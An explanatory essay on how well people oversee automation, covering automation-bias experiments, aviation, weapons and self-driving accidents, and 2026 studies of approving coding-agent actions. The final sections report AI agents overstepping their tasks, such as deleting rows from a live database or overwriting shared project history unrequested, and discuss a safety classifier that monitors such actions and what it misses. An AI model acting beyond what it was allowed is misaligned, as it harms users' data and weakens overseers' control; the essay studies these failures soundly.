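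A person who relies on a machine can fail in two ways. She commits an error of omission if she misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and an error of commission if she follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, measured both. Her experiment is the one that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*

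In one experiment, eighty students steered a symbol with a joystick, watched gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

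| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. The students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six. The 3% is a little low because Skitka counted any response to the six unannounced events, even a wrong one, as noticing. That can explain only a small part of the gap, since the same rule applied to both groups.

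The aid nevertheless improved the overall score, because it helped with 88 events and harmed performance on at most 12. An employer who looked only at the average would keep the aid, and for most purposes would be right to. But the experiment counted every event equally, so the average is a poor guide if the missed events are the ones that matter, as they would be if one of the six unannounced events were an engine fire.

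Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap as a warning about modern cockpits, but the participants were undergraduates who took part for course credit and had ten minutes of practice. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested professional airline pilots in a simulator, who missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to report or handle. All the pilots who received a false engine fire warning shut the engine down, although they insisted in interviews that such a warning would not be enough to make them do so. Two-person crews were no better than individuals at catching what the automation missed.

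Experience helped more in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study in which radiologists rated breast X-rays after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When that rating was right, the least and the most experienced radiologists were both correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in only 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%.

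Researchers disagree about why people defer to machines. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, discuss one account based on mental shortcuts and another based on excessive trust. Excessive trust does not easily explain the behavior of the students in Skitka's study. They thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they trusted it less than it deserved and still let it mislead them. Telling users that an AI system makes mistakes may therefore change their opinion of it without changing what they do.

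### Taking over, and losing the skill

After noticing a failure, a person may also have to take over the machine's work. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. The system's role ranged from no assistance, through advice, to full automation. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

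Those who had been working under full automation took longer to decide than those who had been working by hand. They also had worse situation awareness, mainly because they understood the situation less well, although they had perceived the basic information about as well as everyone else. People who had kept some part in the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attribute the difference to passively receiving an answer instead of actively working through the problem. According to a presentation published by NASA, the more a system automates, the greater the benefit while it works and the greater the problems when it fails.

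The participants had spent too little time with the expert system to lose their skills, so the experiment measures only their lack of an up-to-date understanding of the situation. Evidence on lost skill has to come from people who use automation at work for months. The best-known recent study is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

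During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen, and their doctors then used it for some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

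The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a decline this large within three months would be alarming. But the study was observational. It did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and it compared different patients before and after AI was introduced. The centres may also have become busier. In the same three months after the introduction, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of the patients they examined with AI, also below the earlier 28.4%. If the AI helps at all, something else probably changed too, perhaps the mix of patients.

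Three months seems short for the doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have become less attentive when no box appeared on the screen, a habit that might be easier to reverse. The study is a reason to measure people's unaided performance regularly after introducing AI, but it is weak evidence for how much skill they lose. It fits Bainbridge's prediction, and it will probably influence the debate more than a before-and-after comparison should until someone runs a trial with a proper control group.

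### Do people and AI do better together?

A defender of human oversight might still argue that a person and a machine together should do better than either alone, because each can correct the other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined.

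On average, people working with automated systems did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, showed signs of a gain.

The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the off-switch game, where deferring to a person who errs more often than the machine can make the outcome worse. A person who is less accurate overall can still improve the outcome if they have information the system lacks or can tell where it is weak.

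All these experiments predate current AI agents, so the averages say little about how people would do with them. The dependence on relative skill is more likely to carry over, and it is unfavourable to human reviewers, because AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found the same pattern with a newer system than most of those in the meta-analysis. They gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 by itself scored about 16 points more than the second group. The doctors had the better diagnostician on the screen in front of them and gained almost nothing from it. (They had no training in how to use it, and GPT-4 is itself now an old model.)

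*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. When participants had to correct every error they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Approval prompts for coding agents can create the same problem as the correction requirement, because approving takes one click while rejecting requires the developer to explain what the agent should do instead. Experiments with coding agents give more direct evidence.

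People could still be useful as a safeguard despite these averages, because the experiments mostly count each error equally, whereas preventing loss of control depends on stopping a few very bad ones. A reviewer who lowers a system's overall accuracy by needlessly overruling it could still be worth having if she stops the rare action that would destroy a company's data. But she would have to be much better at recognising catastrophic errors than ordinary ones, and the pilots who shut down an engine because of a false warning give some reason to doubt that people are.

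### Is it irrational not to check?

The word "complacency" implies that the person has done something wrong. Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to this in *Attention and Complacency*. Someone watching several displays can look at only one at a time. An ideal observer would divide her attention according to how often each display is likely to show a problem and how much harm a miss would do. Even she would seldom look at a very reliable machine, so she would miss some of its failures. To establish complacency, researchers would therefore have to show that people looked at the machine less often than an ideal observer would, not just that they missed failures.

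The objection has some force against the flight simulation. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would monitor the gauges, then recorded how many gauge failures they missed. The objection also explains why people did well when the gauges were their only task. It may even explain why the variable group did better, since a machine whose reliability keeps changing needs closer monitoring.

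People in the constant group caught failures at about the same rate whether the computer missed 2 of the 16 malfunctions or 7. This does not fit Moray and Inagaki's argument, because an ideal observer would have watched the less reliable computer much more closely. However, the subgroups were small, so the study could have missed a real difference. Skitka's students are harder for Moray and Inagaki to explain, because they could check an instruction just by glancing at a gauge they knew was accurate, although they had little at stake.

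Even where skipping the check is rational for the operator, it may be a bad decision for everyone else. Suppose that a check costs the operator $1 and always reveals a fault, and that a fault occurs in 1 case in 10,000. An undetected fault costs the operator $5,000 and costs other people $1 million. For the operator, the expected loss from leaving a case unchecked is

$5,000 ÷ 10,000 = $0.50

She would be paying $1 to save 50 cents, so a self-interested operator does not check. For everyone together, the expected loss is

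($5,000 + $1,000,000) ÷ 10,000 = $100.50

The check is therefore worth about a hundred times what it costs. Skipping it is in the operator's own interest, but leaves everyone else with an expected loss of $100 per case. Training her to be more attentive would not help, because she skips the check deliberately. Checking would become worth her while if she had to pay slightly more than half of one percent of the damage to others.

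The calculation also assumes that she knows the fault rate. Suppose she has checked 1,000 cases and found no faults. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, she would still have had about a 37% chance of finding none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At that rate, an unchecked case would cost her $5 on average, five times the cost of checking it. A long run of good behaviour persuades people to stop checking, often well before the run is long enough to justify it. If an AI agent's developer updates it every few weeks, part of the record may also come from an earlier version.

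A check can miss most faults and still be worth its cost. One that catches only a third of them, as the constant group did, saves everyone together $33.50 for each dollar spent. Over a million cases, there would be about 100 faults. The checks would cost $1 million and prevent about $33 million in losses, but about 67 faults would still get through.

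## What did operators do when automated weapons, aircraft and cars went wrong?

People in those experiments risked little by missing a fault. Soldiers, pilots and test drivers have done similar work with lives at stake. For five of the six cases that follow, official investigators reconstructed what the machine showed its operators and what the operators did. Operators failed to prevent deaths in four cases and avoided disaster in two.

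### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, which puts the operator in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

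The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The crew of the battery saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight towards them. The system also sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and no answer came. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, gives the crew about one minute to decide. They fired. (The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the whole interval from classification to destruction at three minutes.)

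The Tornado had not answered because its transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power. The aircrew did not know about the fault. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world, not only those Iraq might have, so an aircraft on a normal descent could match them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

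The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, and the weapon responded to their commands. But they did not understand what they were looking at, because almost everything they knew about the target came from the system that had misidentified it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

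Commanders then left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by a US Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how this safeguard failed. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, so the interceptor's own seeker locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

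The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. He had the authority to stop an attack, and the system followed its settings, but he misunderstood what his order would do. Operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an F/A-18.

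The Army had reason to expect both mistakes. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but that operators' training did not include this information. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed for situation awareness had atrophied.

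The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, thought that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, and that this war did not involve one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had recognised every real missile and mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms along with nine true ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been false. The only target that US Patriot units engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the war was the Tornado, a friendly aircraft.

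After the second shootdown, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so in his view the requirement took Patriot out of combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the requirement was never tested against one.

### Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night, at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft without the autopilot.

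The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that the flight computers had detected inconsistent airspeed readings but did not display a message saying so. The screen instead listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and of some of the protections that normally prevent a stall. Within about 11 seconds the second pilot said they had lost the speeds. Neither pilot connected this with the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which they had practised in a simulator some months earlier with different symptoms and no error messages.

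The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded for 54 seconds. A stalled wing no longer produces enough lift, and the remedy is to push the nose down. Neither pilot mentioned the warning, and the one flying kept pulling the nose up.

The warning then became misleading. The system treated its measurements as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was very low, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice he seems to have reacted by pulling up, which stopped the warning. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, also disappeared and reappeared. It was indicating a slight climb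 when the stall warning began.

The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board. The BEA thought that, about two minutes after the disconnection, only an extremely purposeful crew with a good grasp of the situation might still have recovered. The pilots had the authority and the will to save the aircraft, and it responded to their controls, but they never understood that it had stalled. In similar incidents, nearly all the crews who heard the stall warning had found it surprising and irrelevant. The two co-pilots had learned about stalls in low-altitude exercises where they expected one.

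Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. It lowered the nose by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor feeding MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta was wrong by about 21 degrees. According to the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019), MCAS kept lowering the nose and the captain kept raising it again, more than 20 times. He then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed about 11 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people.

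The pilots' control column was shaking to warn of a stall, and their speed and altitude readings disagreed. No cockpit indication identified MCAS, and Boeing had left it out of the flight manual. The pilots could see and feel the effect of MCAS, and they had a switch that would have cut power to the stabiliser's motor, but they did not recognise that the switch would solve the problem.

After that crash, Boeing told pilots to use the switch. On 10 March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight did so when a sensor failed shortly after take-off. They then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, but at that speed the forces on the tail were too great. They restored the power, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The crew had understood the fault well enough to choose the recommended remedy, but it did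 not give them back control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, objected that Ethiopia's report included too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power and so let the speed build up. That criticism is fair, but a remedy that works only below a certain speed is a poor last defence for a crew dealing with shaking, warnings and a nose that keeps being forced down.

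Boeing designed MCAS on the assumption that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. According to a report by a US House of Representatives committee (2020), Boeing knew that one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic.

### The Uber test car

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 warned its operator too late for her to brake. The NTSB report and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explain much of the delay. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but a feature called action suppression held back any braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added it so that the car would not make violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left,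 the car could no longer avoid the crash, and Uber relied on the operator to make an emergency stop when braking could only soften the impact.

Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and had reduced the crew from two operators to one. The remaining operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for long periods throughout the trip. A camera recorded her, but the company rarely checked how its operators behaved.

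The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. The first condition to fail was therefore seeing the danger, even though the road ahead of the operator was lit. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture. It also called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber was relying on a kind of attention that people typically fail to sustain. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and Volvo's braking system, and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

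### Two successes

Stanislav Petrov's decision in September 1983 is harder to check, because no official investigation is public and most of the story comes from interviews he gave years later. He was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. The warning was shown on the screens as highly reliable. Petrov decided within about five minutes to report a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

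Petrov doubted the warning partly because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was also new and he did not fully trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches, although missiles would not yet have come into its view. None of this was conclusive, and he later put the chance that the attack was real at about even. He understood the system well enough to suspect it and was willing to contradict it, but he didn't control any weapons. If he had reported the warning as genuine, his superiors might still have waited for radar confirmation, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war.

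On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011) describes what followed. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took over by hand, amid repeated warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast. About two minutes later, the flight control computers accepted a false reading that the nose was much too high and pushed it down sharply. The captain pulled back at once, but at first the aircraft did not respond. It dropped 650 feet before he regained control. Less than three minutes after the first dive, it pitched down again and lost another 400 feet.

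The crew declared an emergency and landed at a remote airfield in Western Australia. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 people seriously, but everyone survived. The captain could not prevent the dives because the computers briefly overrode him, but he could limit them because the computers soon returned control and the aircraft had plenty of altitude.

### What made the difference

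| Case | Time available | Evidence apart from the faulty system | Condition that failed or held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Tornado | About 1 minute | Almost none | Understanding failed |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | A few minutes at most | Enough to abort, in the Army board's view | Understanding of the order's effect failed |
| Air France 447 | 4 min 23 s, perhaps 2 min of it usable | Valid pitch and altitude readings | Understanding failed |
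| Lion Air | About 11 minutes | Readings from the second sensor's side | Understanding failed |
| Ethiopian Airlines | About 6 minutes | Boeing's warning after the first crash | The machine did not respond to the remedy |
| Uber | 5.6 seconds | The road ahead | Seeing failed |
| Petrov | Under 30 minutes; he used about 5 | Silent radar; knowledge of strategy | All five held |
| Qantas 72 | 2 minutes of warning, then seconds | Other instruments; daylight | Control failed briefly; the rest held |

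Operators who had more time did not always do better. The Lion Air pilots had about twice as long as Petrov took and still crashed, while the Qantas captain landed safely even though he had to respond to each dive within seconds. More time helps only if the operator can use it to learn more about what is happening.

Independent information explains more of the outcomes. The two Airbus cases are the most instructive pair because the aircraft were of the same type, the trouble began with false air data, and both crews disregarded a stall warning. The warning was false on the Qantas flight, where the captain was right to ignore it, but true on the Air France flight, so no simple rule about trusting or distrusting the machine would have saved both aircraft. The Qantas crew flew in daylight and could compare the captain's faulty display with the first officer's and with the standby instruments.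 The Air France crew were in cloud at night but had correct altitude and pitch readings, and the second pilot told his colleague that all three instruments showed the aircraft climbing. Having good evidence was therefore not enough for the Air France crew, or for the Uber operator, who had the best evidence of anyone but wasn't looking at it.

The outcome also depended on whether the operator could safely do very little. Petrov could call the alarm false and still leave his superiors some time to correct him when the radar results came in. On the Air France flight, the control system would have kept the aircraft practically level if the pilot had left the nose alone and just kept the wings steady. The Patriot crew could have let the Tornado come closer, but waiting looked like the most dangerous choice because they believed a missile was about to hit them. In these cases restraint was, or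 would have been, enough. It could not have saved the 737 MAX or the pedestrian in Tempe, because the machine was already doing the harm and someone had to find the right action in time.

Training probably contributed, but eight events are too few to tell how much. Petrov was an engineer, and the Qantas captain had been a US Navy fighter pilot. The Air France co-pilots had nearly 9,500 flying hours between them, but little of it had prepared them to fly by hand at high altitude.

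Luck played a part, and the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight is close to a controlled comparison. The day before the crash, a different crew flew the aircraft from Bali to Jakarta with the same sensor fault, and MCAS pushed the nose down on them too. They cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and completed the flight. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit, with no controls to hold or checklist to read, and Bloomberg reported in 2019 that he worked out the solution. In the airline simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, a second crew member did not help pilots catch what the automation missed, but a person with nothing else to do may be more useful than a second busy one.

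### The corrections nobody records

The crew that saved the Lion Air aircraft on 28 October reported some of its faults in the maintenance log, but not the continuous stall warning or the switch they had used. Indonesia's investigators listed the incomplete report as a contributing factor in the crash, because neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew what had happened. If the next day's flight had also landed safely, few people outside the airline would have heard that a pilot had overruled MCAS.

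The six cases can show how human oversight fails, and that it sometimes works, but they can't show how often it fails, because accidents lead to investigations and most successful corrections go unrecorded. Ten known failures could mean that operators succeed half the time, if there were also 10 successes, or 99.9% of the time, if there were 10,000. Famous successes such as Petrov's don't help estimate the rate, since people remember them for being extraordinary.

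Even the Patriot record, which has good totals, does not give the operators' failure rate. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, or 18%, the figure in Hawley's earlier report. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the same two mistakes come to about one in 20,000. Calculating the operators' failure rate would also require knowing how often Patriot misidentified a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire. For the 1991 Gulf War, Hawley mentions only anecdotes of close calls.

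Successes can also hide a danger when operators report them poorly. Before the Air France accident, other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise without straying far from their flight paths. The airline, Airbus and the authorities took this as a sign that the existing procedure controlled the risk. The BEA found that these crews had never applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and their imprecise reports made this hard to notice.

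In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights and records the problems the crew meet and the errors they make. Crews are told they will not be punished for what the observer sees. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarised several thousand such flights. Crews dealt successfully with about nine in ten of the outside problems, such as bad weather or an equipment fault. They did not notice, or did not respond to, about 45% of their own errors, most of which did no harm. Crews may behave better with an observer on board, as the BEA suspected they did during inspections at Air France, so the figures for unobserved flights could be somewhat worse.

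Holbrook and colleagues (2019), in NASA's *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, used an estimate from similar observations that pilots have to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. That is about 49 million interventions in the roughly 244 million flights over ten years. There were 388 accidents in the same period, and human error contributed to about 310 of them if it played a part in 80%. On these figures, pilots intervened successfully about 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed.

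The ratio is useful evidence that pilots are not only a source of error, but it greatly overstates how many crashes they prevent. A malfunction can be as minor as a failed light, and most of those 49 million flights would not have crashed if the pilot had done nothing for a while. The ratio is also weak evidence of how well operators handle automation that acts wrongly while appearing to work, which is what Petrov and the Patriot crews had to judge.

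A better count would include only cases where harm would have followed without the person. Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars, attempted this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). Its cars drove 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, nearly always with a trained operator at the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, the company could simulate what the car and other road users would have done otherwise. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts on the road, and the simulations produced another 29 that the operators had apparently prevented.

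The operators therefore averted 29 of 47 contacts, or 62%. This is only a rough measure of their success, because most of the actual contacts were largely the fault of other drivers, and an operator can do little about a car that hits hers from behind. The company also ran the simulations itself, and many of the contacts would have been slight. Still, the study comes closer than any collection of accidents to measuring what a person on the loop adds, and its method could work wherever engineers can replay a situation without the person in it.

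## How well do people check the actions of AI agents?

Approvals of a coding agent's actions are easier to count than a pilot's corrections because software can log every request and answer. Companies and researchers published several studies of these approvals in 2026. In one experiment with 1,053 people, only about one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command.

### What a permission prompt shows

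According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, reads and searches files without asking, but by default it asks the user before running a command or changing a file. The user can approve or refuse the request, or tell Claude Code to stop asking about commands of that kind.

A user who is asked to approve an agent's command sees its text, which may reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports belong to both groups). For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

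A command that a reviewer understands can be safe in one place and harmful in another. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. That command follows instructions stored in the project, so its effect depends on them. AI systems that judged such commands by their text alone blocked both the dangerous ones and their harmless counterparts. A person has the same difficulty unless she opens the files, which takes far longer than approving the command.

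Approval fatigue is a decline in attention caused by having to approve one action after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier article, and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because if one action in a thousand were dangerous, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

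Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely. They probably do, but they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach. The contrast does show that users are willing to say no when they have an opinion.

Many users have stopped answering approval prompts. Anthropic says that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. No human is in the loop in those sessions, even if the product's documentation describes an approval step.

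Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents approved actions this way more often than those who did not, so warning people about the danger may not be enough. The volunteers described their own habits, and they seem more likely to understate their carelessness than to exaggerate it.

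Some of this may be a sensible change in how people supervise agents. Wu and colleagues cite records of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users had moved from approving actions beforehand (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"). Whether that makes them safer depends on whether they interrupt in time to prevent harm.

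### Anthropic's experiment

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans would no longer ask users to approve actions by default. The new default, called auto mode, instead uses a classifier, an AI model that judges whether an action is safe to run. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

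To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The classifier judged the same commands.

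The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also published the number of cases in which only one of them was right, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

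With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points either way. That rate is well below the 33% that people caught in the flight simulation after getting used to steady automation, even though a prompt interrupts the work and requires an answer and a drifting gauge doesn't.

A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two had failed independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. A company that puts a person behind an automatic check should therefore not estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the two failure rates.

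People also refused dangerous commands less often later in the session, about 17% of them early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Mackworth's experiment with the double-jumping pointer is better evidence that detection declines over a session, although the decline there was much smaller.

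### How much weight it can bear

The counts come from Anthropic's announcement of a product change, which it had an interest in justifying. Anthropic also reports that users of auto mode on its business plans produce about 25% more code submissions, which gives it a commercial reason to remove the prompts. These motives don't make the counts wrong, and the vendor recorded the testers' answers. But the article does not list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

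A bigger problem is that the testers were not working on their own projects. They had no files or customers to protect, and they had an incentive to finish the session. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that how closely people check an agent depends on the importance of the task, the consequences of the action, their trust in the agent and time pressure. A developer with access to her employer's customer database would presumably check more carefully than a paid tester, so she would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But even if she caught five times as many, she would still miss almost a third, and the strong claim would still fail.

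Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were doing their own work, which answers one objection to the experiment, but they had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in habits or projects. Another AI model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

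The classifier misses cases too. In the experiment, it let through 11% of commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the history of a shared project.

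Some of those 52 actions were in the set because an employee had refused them. People working on their own projects evidently stop some dangerous actions, though nobody knows what share. Anthropic said the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually checks every action, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Other research has mostly found the same. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of those that overstepped its task. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. He pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and wanted more independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's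 claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

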